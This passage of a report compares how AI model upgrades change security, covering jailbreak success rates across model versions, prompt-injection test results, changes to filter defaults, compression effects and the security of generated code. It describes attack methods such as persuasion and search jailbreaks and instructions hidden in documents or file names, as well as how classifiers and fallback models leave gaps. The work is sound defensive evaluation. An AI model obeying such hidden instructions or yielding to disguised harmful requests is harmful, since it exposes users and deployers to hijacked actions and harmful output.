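GPT-4.1, the successor to GPT-4o, may be a commercial example. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, the company trained it to follow instructions more closely and literally than its predecessors, which guessed more freely at what people meant. In *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety*, Zang reports that one customer's resistance to prompt injection fell from 94% to 71% after switching to GPT-4.1, and attributes the drop to this change. Zang works for Promptfoo, which makes tools for this kind of testing.

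A model that follows instructions literally can also fail where those instructions have gaps, even without any hidden text. SplxAI's *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025) describes more than 1,000 simulated attacks on a financial chatbot. With a system prompt written for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 failed at least twice as often as GPT-4o (the report gives both "more than 2x" and three times). Lightly editing the prompt to follow OpenAI's advice didn't help, but rewriting it from scratch made the chatbot much more resistant. The rewrite took four to five hours, according to Dominik Jurinčić, one of the researchers, in CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. GPT-4o may have been filling gaps in the old prompt by inferring what the developer wanted. SplxAI sells security testing, and it keeps its full list of attacks private, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison exactly.

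Larger comparisons don't support a general rule that more capable models are easier to hijack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which analyses a public attack competition, found that a model's family and training method mattered more than its general ability. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested 19 models as agents and found only a weak correlation (−0.28) between general ability and successful injections, with more capable models hijacked slightly less often. General ability isn't the same as literal obedience, so these results don't rule out that GPT-4.1's literal obedience made it easier to hijack. But they suggest that a provider can make a model more capable without making it easier to hijack.

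### New inputs and abilities

Safety training can only use examples of what developers expect a model to read and do. A new version that also accepts images, runs programs or reads far longer documents may face attacks that those examples didn't cover.

New tools can increase the harm an attack causes even if the model resists attacks as well as before. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can change a database. The furniture shop's risk goes up, for example, if its assistant could previously only draft replies and can now issue refunds.

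Protections designed for conversation may also fail against attacks that arrive by other routes. In the INFUSE tests, attackers hid instructions in places such as file names, configuration files and terminal output. Nguyen and colleagues found that filters built to screen chats let about 44% of attacks succeed on an especially difficult subset. This is the best evidence here that older defences can miss new routes of attack, although it concerns separate filters and not the models' own safety training.

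Longer contexts increase a model's exposure to hidden instructions. If one document in 1,000 contains a hidden instruction, an assistant that reads five documents has a 0.5% chance of encountering at least one, while an assistant that reads 500 has a 39% chance. Reading more may also make a model worse at resisting these instructions, but this is less certain. Attacks succeeded more often against the INFUSE models that took more steps on ordinary tasks (a correlation of about 0.50). This relationship disappeared within individual models, so the extra steps may not be the cause.

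Adding image input to a model can weaken its security in two ways. It gives attackers another place to put instructions, and the extra training needed to use images can make the model refuse fewer harmful requests. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, one of the harmless datasets that weakened safety consisted of instructions about images.

Stronger reasoning could weaken security, but the support for this claim is mostly argument rather than experiments. *Silent Egress* (2026) suggests that better reasoning could help a model carry out an attacker's multi-step instructions, but its experiments used one small model. Visible reasoning could also leak information. If the shop shows customers the assistant's reasoning, it might include another customer's address that the final reply leaves out, and a filter that checks only the reply would miss it.

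### Changes in refusal policy

Sometimes a provider intends a new model to answer more requests. According to Zang, when a request has both legitimate and harmful uses, GPT-5 tries to give a safe partial answer or an alternative, where an older model might have refused outright. For example, if a customer asks the furniture shop's assistant how to open an antique cabinet without its key, the old model refuses, while the new one explains in general terms what a locksmith would do and recommends hiring one.

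Most shops would prefer the second answer, but it can break systems that depended on the first. If the shop's software forwards refused requests to staff, it may no longer forward this one. Zang also recommends checking whether a helpful alternative triggers a tool by accident. An assistant makes the problem worse if it declines to discuss a customer's complaint but offers a refund instead.

Making a model refuse fewer harmless requests could also make it refuse fewer harmful ones. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies this with harmless requests reworded so that a model initially refuses them. It trains the model to answer these requests normally and examines when this also makes the model more willing to answer harmful ones. A provider trying to make its model less cautious faces a related risk, but the experiment uses specially built examples, so it can't show how often official updates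 have this effect.

Testers can count a lecture or safe alternative separately from an answer that gives the requested help, as Cao and colleagues did, so that they don't mistake a switch to safe alternatives for a loss of protection.

### Compressed and cheaper models

Large models are expensive to run, so providers also offer cheaper versions. Quantisation stores a model's weights less precisely, and distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's outputs. Either method could preserve most of the original model's abilities but lose some of its safety behaviour.

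Quantisation is most likely to change a model's close decisions. Suppose a model scores a refusal at 5.2 and a harmful answer at 5.0, and chooses the higher. If rounding the weights shifts each score by 0.15 in the wrong direction, the model gives the harmful answer. The same shift wouldn't affect a question on which the correct answer leads by 3 points, so average ability might barely change. Guo and colleagues found that refusals depend on a narrow set of changes in the final layers, which makes this explanation plausible, but they studied fine-tuning, not compression.

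Distillation can lose a larger model's refusals if its example answers contain few of them. It can also pass on mistakes. *Self-Study Reconsidered* examined models that write training material from documents. When a document contained an instruction, the model often followed it, and its answer became part of another model's training material. Compliance was above 85% for most combinations of model and instruction. A provider could therefore train an injected behaviour into a smaller model even if nobody attacked that model directly.

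Cheaper models aren't always easier to attack, though. In INFUSE, attackers compromised GPT-5 Nano less often than the larger GPT-5. The small Qwen3 model in *Self-Study Reconsidered* resisted because it lacked the ability to comply, but the next small model may be capable enough to carry out the attack.

These comparisons involve models of different sizes, not one model before and after compression, so they are weak evidence about the effects of compression. A deployer who moves to a cheaper tier should treat it as a different model and repeat its security tests.

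### Filters that change with the model

The clearest documented changes are in the filters around a model. Zang warns that newer stable versions of Google's Gemini don't block harmful content by default, while other versions block content with a medium or higher probability of being harmful. An older version of Google's documentation gives the same defaults, but they have since changed. According to Google's *Safety settings*, adjustable filters are now off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* gives the same default, although a code example on that page still lists medium as the default.

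In September 2024, *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024) announced new versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash. Google no longer applied safety filters to these versions by default, so that developers could choose their own settings. A developer who had relied on the old default could therefore lose the filters by changing only the version number.

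On Google Cloud, "block none" lets content through but still returns scores for how harmful it may be, while "off" returns no scores. A deployer whose software uses those scores to alert staff would lose the alerts too under "off".

The practical effect depends on the product. Google says its models are inherently safe enough that most uses don't need extra filtering, and some protections, including those for child safety, stay on. The adjustable filters mainly cover harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content. They might stop the furniture shop's assistant from sending an abusive reply, but they weren't designed to catch a fraudulent refund. The current Gemini API also has a jailbreak filter, which is off unless the developer enables it.

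Setting every filter explicitly protects against changes to the defaults, but the same setting may have a different effect on the next model. Google Cloud says that it doesn't update the adjustable filter for a model it has already released, but may use a different one for a future model. The filters don't have their own version numbers. ChrisMICDUP reported on Google's developer forum that the same code and message produced different safety ratings after a move from Gemini 1.5 Pro version 001 to 002. A reply suggested that the filter had probably changed.

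An update can also make a model block too much. Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* describes an update to a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro that apparently stopped developers' filter settings from working. Apps that supported survivors of sexual violence became unusable because the model blocked discussion of the subject.

### Why outsiders can rarely identify the cause

A single release often changes several things. The September 2024 Gemini update brought new weights, fewer refusals and filters that were off by default. If a deployer saw more harmful replies afterwards, it could switch the filters on to see whether they fixed the problem. If they didn't, the deployer could not tell whether the cause was a deliberate change in refusal policy or accidental damage during training. Separating the two causes would require a version trained with only one of those changes, which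 only Google could make.

A model that no longer recognises harm can have the same refusal rate as one that recognises it but complies anyway. Cao and colleagues could distinguish them because they had the weights and could read the models' internal activity. Customers who use a model through an API usually see only its outputs, so they can't tell the two apart by counting refusals.

Providers' explanations help but may be incomplete. OpenAI said it trained GPT-4.1 to follow instructions more literally, which fits the failures Zang and SplxAI reported. But OpenAI also advertised better coding and use of long contexts, and it published no safety report for the model. Results improved sharply after SplxAI rewrote the system prompt, which shows that at least some of the failures came from how the model and the prompt interacted, but doesn't show which part of the training made the old prompt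 stop working.

A deployer can often fix a regression without knowing its cause. Zang's customer did so by adding an output filter, restricting the agent's tools and updating the system prompt. Because the customer made these changes together, the fix doesn't show what had gone wrong or whether the next update could cause the same problem.

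## Resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection from one version to the next

A newer model often resists attacks better than the one it replaces, as deployers might expect, since its provider has had longer to study attacks and train against them. But in several comparisons the newer version did clearly worse, most recently after what looked like a minor update.

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tried to jailbreak Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the later Fable 5, and Fable 5.1, which succeeded Fable 5 in September 2026. Franco started with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, malware, privacy and child safety. Another language model, with its safeguards removed, turned the requests into attacks without human help.

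All three models faced two types of attack. In a search attack, the attacker model tries a series of rewordings and uses the target's replies to decide what to try next. In a persuasion attack, it rewrites the request once to make it sound legitimate and gets no feedback. Each model faced every request once under each type of attack, which makes 15,652 attempts, counting each search as one.

Automatic judges often overestimate how often attacks succeed, so Franco scored the replies in two stages. A scoring model flagged apparent successes during the attacks, then five models from five companies judged each flagged reply. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of the five found the reply harmful. Many of the flagged replies did not meet this threshold, including 46% of those from persuasion attacks on Fable 5.

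| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both attack types | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Search attacks | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion attacks | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Share of attempts the model answered | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Search attacks, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion attacks, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

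Attacks succeeded less than half as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8. They succeeded three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, making the newest model the weakest of the three. Each model faced more than 15,000 attempts, so differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. Franco also tried fixed disguises, such as encoding the request, on the two older models, but these almost never worked (0.17% against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5).

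The four-vote rule affects the comparison between Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8. When Franco required only one vote, Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Fable 5.1 (10.39% against 9.91%), but with all five required, it did much better (1.37% against 4.11%). Fable 5 was the most resistant model in both cases. The evidence that Fable 5.1 is weaker than Fable 5 is therefore firmer than the evidence that it is weaker than Opus 4.8.

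### Where each model failed

The three models had different weak points. Opus 4.8 was weakest on technical requests, where attacks succeeded 26.7% of the time for phishing and ransomware and 21.9% for developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Both Fable models stayed at or near zero on these. Fable 5.1 was weakest where a request could pass for professional or creative work, with attacks succeeding 45.6% of the time for psychological manipulation, 31.7% for white-collar crime and 27.6% for violence or gore. Fable 5 did best overall but was the worst of the three on misinformation, where attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time.

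Fable 5.1 also resisted search attacks on child-safety requests better than Fable 5 did, with the success rate falling from 10.17% to 5.49%. But the success rate of persuasion attacks on criminal and economic requests rose from 0.5% to 15.7%. The operators of a service for teenagers and a tax-advice service could each have tested this update on the requests they cared about and reached opposite conclusions.

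### Counting only the attempts a model answered

Fable 5 returned nothing on almost half of the attempts, so those attacks could not succeed. When Franco counted only the attempts that got an answer, search attacks worked about equally well on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and only somewhat better on Fable 5.1. Fable 5's advantage against search attacks had therefore come largely from its empty responses. The result for persuasion attacks hardly changed, as they still worked nearly 14 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5.

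A deployer is still protected when the model doesn't answer, so the rates for all attempts matter more. The answered-only rates help explain what changed, but they aren't directly comparable because each covers only the attempts that a particular model answered, and a model that answers fewer may be leaving out the most dangerous ones.

The cause of the empty responses is also unclear. Some may have come from Anthropic's safeguard classifiers. Anthropic adjusted Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards to block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, so part of the difference between the two versions could come from the filters rather than the model weights.

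### A different attacker for the newest model

The study's main weakness is that Franco changed the attacker between rounds. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Some months later, a newer 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model attacked Fable 5.1, because the first was no longer the strongest available. Franco also changed the model that scored replies to guide the search attacks. If the new attacker is more effective, Fable 5.1 would look less secure than Fable 5 even if the two were equally resistant.

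Franco argues that this can't explain the whole difference, because the two attackers are similar in size and origin, and a stronger attacker shouldn't have made attacks on child-safety requests less successful. The second point is fair, but it only shows that Fable 5.1 improved on child safety by enough to outweigh any gain in the attacker's skill.

Franco also expects a stronger attacker to help both types of attack about equally, whereas the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 was large for persuasion and, among answered attempts, "exactly zero" for search. This argument is weaker because the study's own results for search, 9.74% and 12.07%, do differ. A better attacker might well help persuasion more, since a persuasion attack depends on a single message, while a poor writer can recover during a search by trying again.

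Franco claims only that the direction of the change is reliable, not its size. Franco has not run the new attacker against Fable 5, a test that would settle the question.

### Anthropic's own tests of the same update

Anthropic's tests used different methods and also found a decline from one version to the next. Its testers sent both versions openly harmful requests in seven languages, without a system prompt. By Anthropic's figures, the rate of harmful responses rose from 3.06% with Fable 5 to 5.33% with Fable 5.1. Because the requests were undisguised, this test measured willingness to help rather than resistance to jailbreaks. But Anthropic's reviewers also found the new model somewhat easier to persuade when a harmful request was presented as legitimate, for example as an academic or historical exercise. Franco's persuasion attacks exploit the same kind of weakness.

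The decline disappeared in Anthropic's chat app, claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions and the two versions scored 99.54% and 99.53%. Deployers who call the API don't get that prompt. Similarly, at the previous release, Anthropic found that Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and dealt with most of the problem by editing the claude.ai prompt. A regression can therefore affect companies that build on a model even if users of the provider's app never see it.

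Anthropic found no such decline in protection against cyberattacks. It gave an automated attacker up to 400 calls to get working attack tools out of each model, and Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and found no jailbreak that worked across tasks. Franco's results are consistent with this, with attacks on cybersecurity requests succeeding 0.28% of the time against Fable 5 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1.

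Other Claude releases also brought both gains and losses. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but is slightly more susceptible to system prompts that ask for harmful behaviour. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 behaved about as safely as Opus 4.8 in long conversations, but its answers on reducing the harm from risky behaviour were sometimes too long and too detailed.

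### Earlier evidence

Liu and colleagues saw the same unevenness in much older models. They first reported on it in 2023, and the latest version of their study, published in March 2026, covers dated snapshots of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and several generations of Llama and Qwen. They ran three automated jailbreak methods on each version and measured how often it rejected the request, using GPT-4 as the judge.

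OpenAI's snapshots didn't improve steadily. The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 generally resisted jailbreaks better than its January 2024 successor. The January 2024 snapshot of GPT-4 was the best of its line against all three jailbreak methods, but the April snapshot that followed was the worst against one of them. GPT-4o did improve, and its newest snapshot resisted best.

The open models were no more predictable. The smallest Qwen model became more resistant over successive generations. The newest generation of a medium-sized one rejected more of the plainly forbidden questions than its predecessors did but fewer of the disguised ones, so a tester who used only the plain questions would have recorded an improvement.

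The Llama results are harder to interpret. Every version rejected almost all the plain questions, even though Meta released the original Llama without any training to refuse. Some of these "rejections" were probably useless replies. If so, a drop in rejections between Llama versions might partly be due to the model getting better at answering.

A version that strongly resists jailbreaks can perform worse on ordinary tasks. The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks better than the other two snapshots, but it correctly classified only 18.9% of film reviews as positive or negative, compared with 87.4% and 74.2% for the others. The November snapshot often ignored the required answer format. Liu and colleagues suspect that new safety systems were responsible, but they could not inspect the model's internals.

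They also tested the gpt-3.5-turbo alias every week from early 2024. The scores shifted in the week of February 16, when OpenAI pointed the alias at a newer snapshot. The weekly tests covered only classification tasks such as the film reviews, because repeating the jailbreak attacks every week would have taken too long. The weekly results therefore don't show how the switch affected jailbreak resistance.

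In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 attack prompts from Discord, Reddit, GitHub and security forums between January and May 2025, altered each one in 71 ways, and ran them on nine commercial models. The failure rate fell from 1.9% for GPT-4 to 0.6% for GPT-4.5, but rose from 1.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

Every model faced the same prompts, so harder attacks can't explain the rise. Attackers are also unlikely to have tailored their prompts to Claude 4 Sonnet, which came out only at the end of the collection period. Emotional manipulation succeeded against it 11.2% of the time, compared with 4.9% across all nine models. Franco's results suggest that at least one Claude update was still vulnerable to persuasion more than a year later.

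The exact rates are less reliable. Gasmi and colleagues call the older OpenAI model GPT-4 in some places and GPT-4o in others, so it isn't clear which upgrade the improvement describes. They also classed 44.9% of all replies as neutral (neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance), including 59.0% of Claude 4 Sonnet's and 29.0% of GPT-4.5's. A judge who drew the line elsewhere could get quite different failure rates. The tests are also all variations on 198 prompts, so they are far from independent.

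### Prompt injection is a separate problem

In prompt injection, unlike in a jailbreak, the user is usually the victim and not the attacker. Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers limited protection against injection, because the hidden instruction may be to do something ordinary, such as forwarding an email. As Zang points out, a model can refuse to write malware and still carry out a malicious action described in a document it reads. An update can therefore make a model worse at resisting jailbreaks and better at resisting injection.

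Fable 5.1 seems to be an example. Anthropic published results from five prompt injection tests of the model and its recent predecessors. The first used 1,804 attacks that the security company Gray Swan selected from public competitions because they worked on several models. The coding and computer-use tests gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each scenario. Gray Swan had trained the attacker on those same scenarios. The browser test used attacks developed against the older Opus 4.7, with ten attempts per scenario.

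| Test | Fable 5 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition attacks, at least one success in 15 attempts | 6.5% | – | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Coding, original attacker | 9.70% | 0.30% | 2.68% | 9.26% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 86.87% | 19.47% | 90.93% | 56.87% |
| Computer use | 2.50% | 2.25% | 0.18% | 0.07% |
| Browser use | 6.04% | 0.28% | 2.09% | 2.64% |

Except in the first row, the figures are the share of all attempts that succeeded. The models ran with extended reasoning and without injection-specific filters. Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 on every test, though only negligibly against the original coding attacker. It improved substantially against the competition attacks and on the computer-use test.

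However, Sonnet 5, an earlier and less capable model, resisted prompt injection far better than the newest model, Fable 5.1, in coding and browser use. A deployer that switched from Sonnet 5 to Fable 5.1 to get better code could have made its assistant easier to hijack.

### When a filter hands the task to an older model

Much of Fable 5.1's poor result in coding came from Opus 4.8, an older model that received the many coding tasks flagged by Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier. With the original attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests, and 9.77% of attacks on it succeeded. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. With the stronger attacker, the classifier passed on about 64% of the requests, and all the successful attacks were again against Opus 4.8.

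A filter meant to stop users from misusing the model had therefore left some of them more exposed to attacks by others. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. The effect didn't appear in the competition attacks, where the success rate was about the same whichever model answered. The effect also doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks that Opus 4.8 received, since the classifier may have let through mostly the milder ones.

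Filters designed for injection helped a great deal. With them on, the stronger coding attacker succeeded 12.80% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 34.09% against Fable 5. In the browser, a mode that also checks each action before the model takes it stopped every attack on Fable 5.1 and all but one on Fable 5. The protections a deployer uses may therefore affect whether it notices a regression in the model.

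### Why rates from different system cards don't line up

Providers publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety, with most major releases. The tests change between releases, so the injection rates in successive cards don't form a reliable trend.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives the results from the Opus 5 card. After 15 attempts, attackers had succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.8% against Fable 5 and 2.0% against Opus 5. In the Fable 5.1 card, the rates are 6.5% for Fable 5 and 4.8% for Opus 5. These rates could have risen without either model becoming weaker, because Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the new results also include answers from fallback models. Comparing the old rate for Opus 4.8 with the new one for Fable 5 would show a rise from 5.5% to 6.5%, even though attacks succeeded about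 half as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8 on the same test.

The difference is even greater in coding. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing site that summarised the original Fable 5 card, gives attack success rates of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8 when the attacker has 200 attempts per scenario. Three months later, Anthropic reported 9.70% for Fable 5 in its new coding test. The first two figures are reasonable evidence that Fable 5 improved on Opus 4.8, but the rise from 0.41% to 9.70% is very weak evidence of a change in Fable 5 because the figures come from different tests.

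Perfect scores can be equally short-lived. According to The Decoder, the Opus 5 card reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. In the later browser test, attackers succeeded in 7 of 110 scenarios without safeguards and in none with Anthropic's strongest protections switched on.

The number of attempts matters too. In an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%:

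$$1 - 0.953^{10} \approx 38\%, \qquad 1 - 0.953^{100} \approx 99\%$$

The gap suggests that some scenarios were easy to break and others held no matter how often the attacker tried. A tester therefore can't extrapolate one version's single-attempt rate to 100 attempts and compare the result with another version's measured rate.

A setting can affect the result as much as the version does. In the computer-use test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.18% of the time with extended reasoning and 3.57% without it. Gray Swan had mislabelled some of these runs in earlier cards because its testers hadn't set the reasoning option explicitly. Newer Claude models switch reasoning on by default, so runs labelled "without thinking" had used it, which spoiled the comparison.

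### Other providers and independent tests

Most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic because its competitors publish less. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gives scores on injection benchmarks but doesn't show how attack success rates change with repeated attempts or between uses such as coding and browsing. Google's card for Gemini 3 describes better resistance than in earlier models but doesn't give absolute attack success rates. Deployers of these models have to take the improvement on trust or measure it themselves.

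Few independent comparisons of agents exist, and at least one conflicts with Anthropic's account of an upgrade. Reco, a security vendor, ran 431 attacks on agents built with Fable 5 and gave the model an overall risk score of 0.044, slightly worse than the older Opus 4.8's 0.036. The score combines prompt injection with other risks, such as disclosing sensitive information. A difference that small could easily be noise, but the result does not support the claim that Fable 5 was a clear improvement for agents in general.

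The most striking regression appeared in another vendor's test, reported by Zang, of a customer's switch from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. Resistance fell from 94% to 71%, so the attack success rate rose nearly fivefold, from 6% to 29%. The failures involved instructions hidden in documents that the agent had looked up.

Zang doesn't say how many attacks the test contained, so the gap could be due to chance. The percentages would fit a test with just 17 attacks, of which the agent resisted 16 before the switch and 12 after it. If the two models were equally secure, a test of that size would still produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in six. With 100 attacks, such a gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Zang also doesn't publish the attacks or the agent's settings, so nobody else can repeat the comparison.

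SplxAI's tests of a financial chatbot, described earlier, make a real regression more plausible. But the evidence still comes from two companies with something to sell, and it covers only two applications. It gives deployers good reason to test this upgrade on their own agents, but it doesn't reliably show how much weaker GPT-4.1 is. Anthropic's tests are better evidence about upgrades generally because Anthropic used the same published procedure on several versions, although it too has an interest in the outcome.

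### Direction, size and consistency

When jailbreak success rates changed between versions, they often changed by a factor of about three. The rate fell by that much from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and rose by that much from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet and from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. The rates remained fairly low. The rise at Fable 5.1 was about 55 extra successes per 1,000 attempts, which would matter little to a shop facing one curious customer but much more to one facing an automated attacker. In Franco's study, successful searches usually needed only one or two rounds of rewording.

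Recent results for prompt injection are more encouraging, at least for Claude. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8, and Fable 5.1 matched or improved on Fable 5 in every test. These results cover only a few updates from one provider, and they don't cover its newest version, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on November 9, 2026.

A new version of a model can be more secure in some ways and less secure in others, and the update from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is the best example. The new version was probably easier to talk into giving harmful answers, harder to hijack through hidden instructions, and better protected against search attacks on child-safety requests. An improvement in any one of these areas would have been a poor guide to the other two.

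None of this shows what share of updates weaken a model. Providers test new versions before release and can fix or hold back those that do badly, so the public sees a favourable selection of versions. Security vendors, by contrast, have an incentive to report dramatic regressions, which help to sell their tests.

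## Security of the code that successive versions write

A model can write insecure code even when nobody is trying to manipulate it with a jailbreak or prompt injection. Suppose a developer at the furniture shop asks a coding assistant for a page where customers can search their old orders. The page works, and the shop publishes it. Months later, somebody discovers that a certain search makes the whole site hang. Going back to an older version of the model won't remove this weakness, because the code is already running in the shop's own software.

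Regressions of this kind are also easy to miss, because unsafe code can work perfectly in normal use. The amount of code at stake is large. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used coding agents every day at work.

### Measuring whether code works and whether it is secure

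A program that does nothing has no weaknesses, so testers need to check function and security on the same program. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that does this, with 119 tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python covering 31 types of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue. In each task, the model receives the start of a file and a comment describing what one function should do, then writes the function. The comment never mentions security, because many developers wouldn't mention it either.

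One set of tests checks that the function does its job. A second set runs it on hostile input and checks, for example, whether the program finishes within a time limit or reads memory it shouldn't. For each task, Peng and colleagues also wrote a secure solution and one that works but is insecure, to confirm that the tests can distinguish the two. Running the code is more reliable than scanning its text for known bad patterns. In one of their examples, a widely used scanner caught two unsafe ways of checking a web address, missed two slightly different unsafe ones, and flagged a safe one.

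Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, in *Smarter, but Not Safer*, introduced two measures based on these results. The functionality-security gap is the share of programs that work minus the share that both work and are secure. The conditional vulnerability rate is the share of working programs that are insecure:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{working}}{\text{all}} - \frac{\text{working and secure}}{\text{all}}, \qquad \text{rate} = \frac{\text{working but insecure}}{\text{working}}$$

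Suppose two versions of a model each write 100 programs:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 80 | 95 |
| Working and secure | 50 | 65 |
| Functionality-security gap | 30 points | 30 points |
| Conditional vulnerability rate | 37.5% | 31.6% |

The new version wrote more programs that were secure, and a larger share of its working programs were secure. But both versions wrote 30 programs that worked and were insecure, so the gap between the number of working programs and the number that were both working and secure did not change. Reporting only this gap would hide the improvement.

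Researchers also measure what happens when a model gets several attempts at a task. If $b$ of the $n$ programs it wrote for a task are both working and secure, the chance that a random selection of $k$ programs includes at least one of them is

$$1 - \binom{n-b}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 2 out of 100 programs are good, the chance of getting at least one good program is 2% with one attempt and 75% with fifty. The gap between the rates of working and secure solutions for one attempt is closer to what developers experience if they accept the first answer. The gap for fifty attempts shows how often a model can solve a task but hardly ever solves it securely.

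### Seven model families over three generations

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, used this benchmark for the largest comparison of successive versions. They tested 32 models from seven families, including three generations of each family's flagship (its most capable model) and smaller "compact" models where available. The Google and OpenAI families are proprietary, and the other five are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of the 119 tasks, 380,800 in total.

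In every family, the newest flagship produced working, secure code more often than the first, but none closed the gap. With one attempt, their gaps ranged from 13 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The table gives the change in each family's gap since its first flagship, in percentage points. A minus sign means the gap narrowed, and brackets mark changes that were not statistically significant.

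| Family | One attempt, middle generation | One attempt, newest | Fifty attempts, middle generation | Fifty attempts, newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | −6.5 | (−2.7) | −11.4 | −10.7 |
| OpenAI | −20.5 | −17.5 | −18.1 | −14.8 |
| Qwen | (+0.5) | −5.0 | +7.4 | (−3.3) |
| DeepSeek | (−1.1) | −9.4 | −11.4 | −16.0 |
| Z.ai | (−1.4) | −4.6 | +4.2 | −7.7 |
| Moonshot | (+0.5) | −3.7 | +3.6 | (no clear change) |
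| MiniMax | (+1.0) | −5.6 | (−0.2) | −8.5 |

Google's one-attempt result resembles the worked example. The share of programs that worked rose from 69% with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 94% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share that both worked and were secure rose by about as much, so the gap between the two shares barely changed. But the share of working programs that were insecure fell from roughly 45% to 30%, which is an improvement for anyone using the code.

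OpenAI's improvement came entirely with GPT-5. The gap was about 3 points wider again with GPT-5.6 Sol, though the researchers didn't test that step for significance. Models from Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot got worse in their middle generation and then improved. With fifty attempts, the middle generations had wider gaps than the first, probably because they no longer found any secure solution to some tasks. Although Qwen's middle flagship specialised in programming, it was clearly the least secure of the three Qwen flagships on six of the 16 weaknesses the researchers examined most closely.

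Choosing a cheaper model can also reduce security, but doesn't always. The researchers made 22 comparisons between compact models and flagships of the same generation, counting results for one attempt and for fifty attempts separately. The gap differed significantly in nine comparisons, and the compact model had the wider gap in eight of them. In the ninth, Gemini 3.7 Flash had a narrower gap than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

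The benchmark predates most of the models, so some of the long-term improvement may come from their having seen it during training. The generations also differ in ways other than training. For example, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered directly, while their successors reasoned before answering.

### Weaknesses that newer versions brought back

GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's newest compact model in the study, showed the clearest regression. It had a higher conditional vulnerability rate than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 weaknesses, and a much higher rate on at least four. Going by the reported differences, the one-attempt gap widened from about 12 points to about 19. GPT-5 mini's API required a more random setting than the one used for Luna, but this difference seems unlikely to explain regressions on so many weaknesses.

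Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost stopped writing code with a weakness called eval injection, but Gemini 3.1 Pro started writing it again. Suppose the furniture shop's staff have a box for quick sums, where they type "3 * 49.90". One shortcut for calculating the answer is to pass the text to the programming language's interpreter, which runs whatever it receives. Anyone who can use the box could then type a command instead of a sum, and the shop's server would run it. A safe program accepts only numbers and arithmetic signs.

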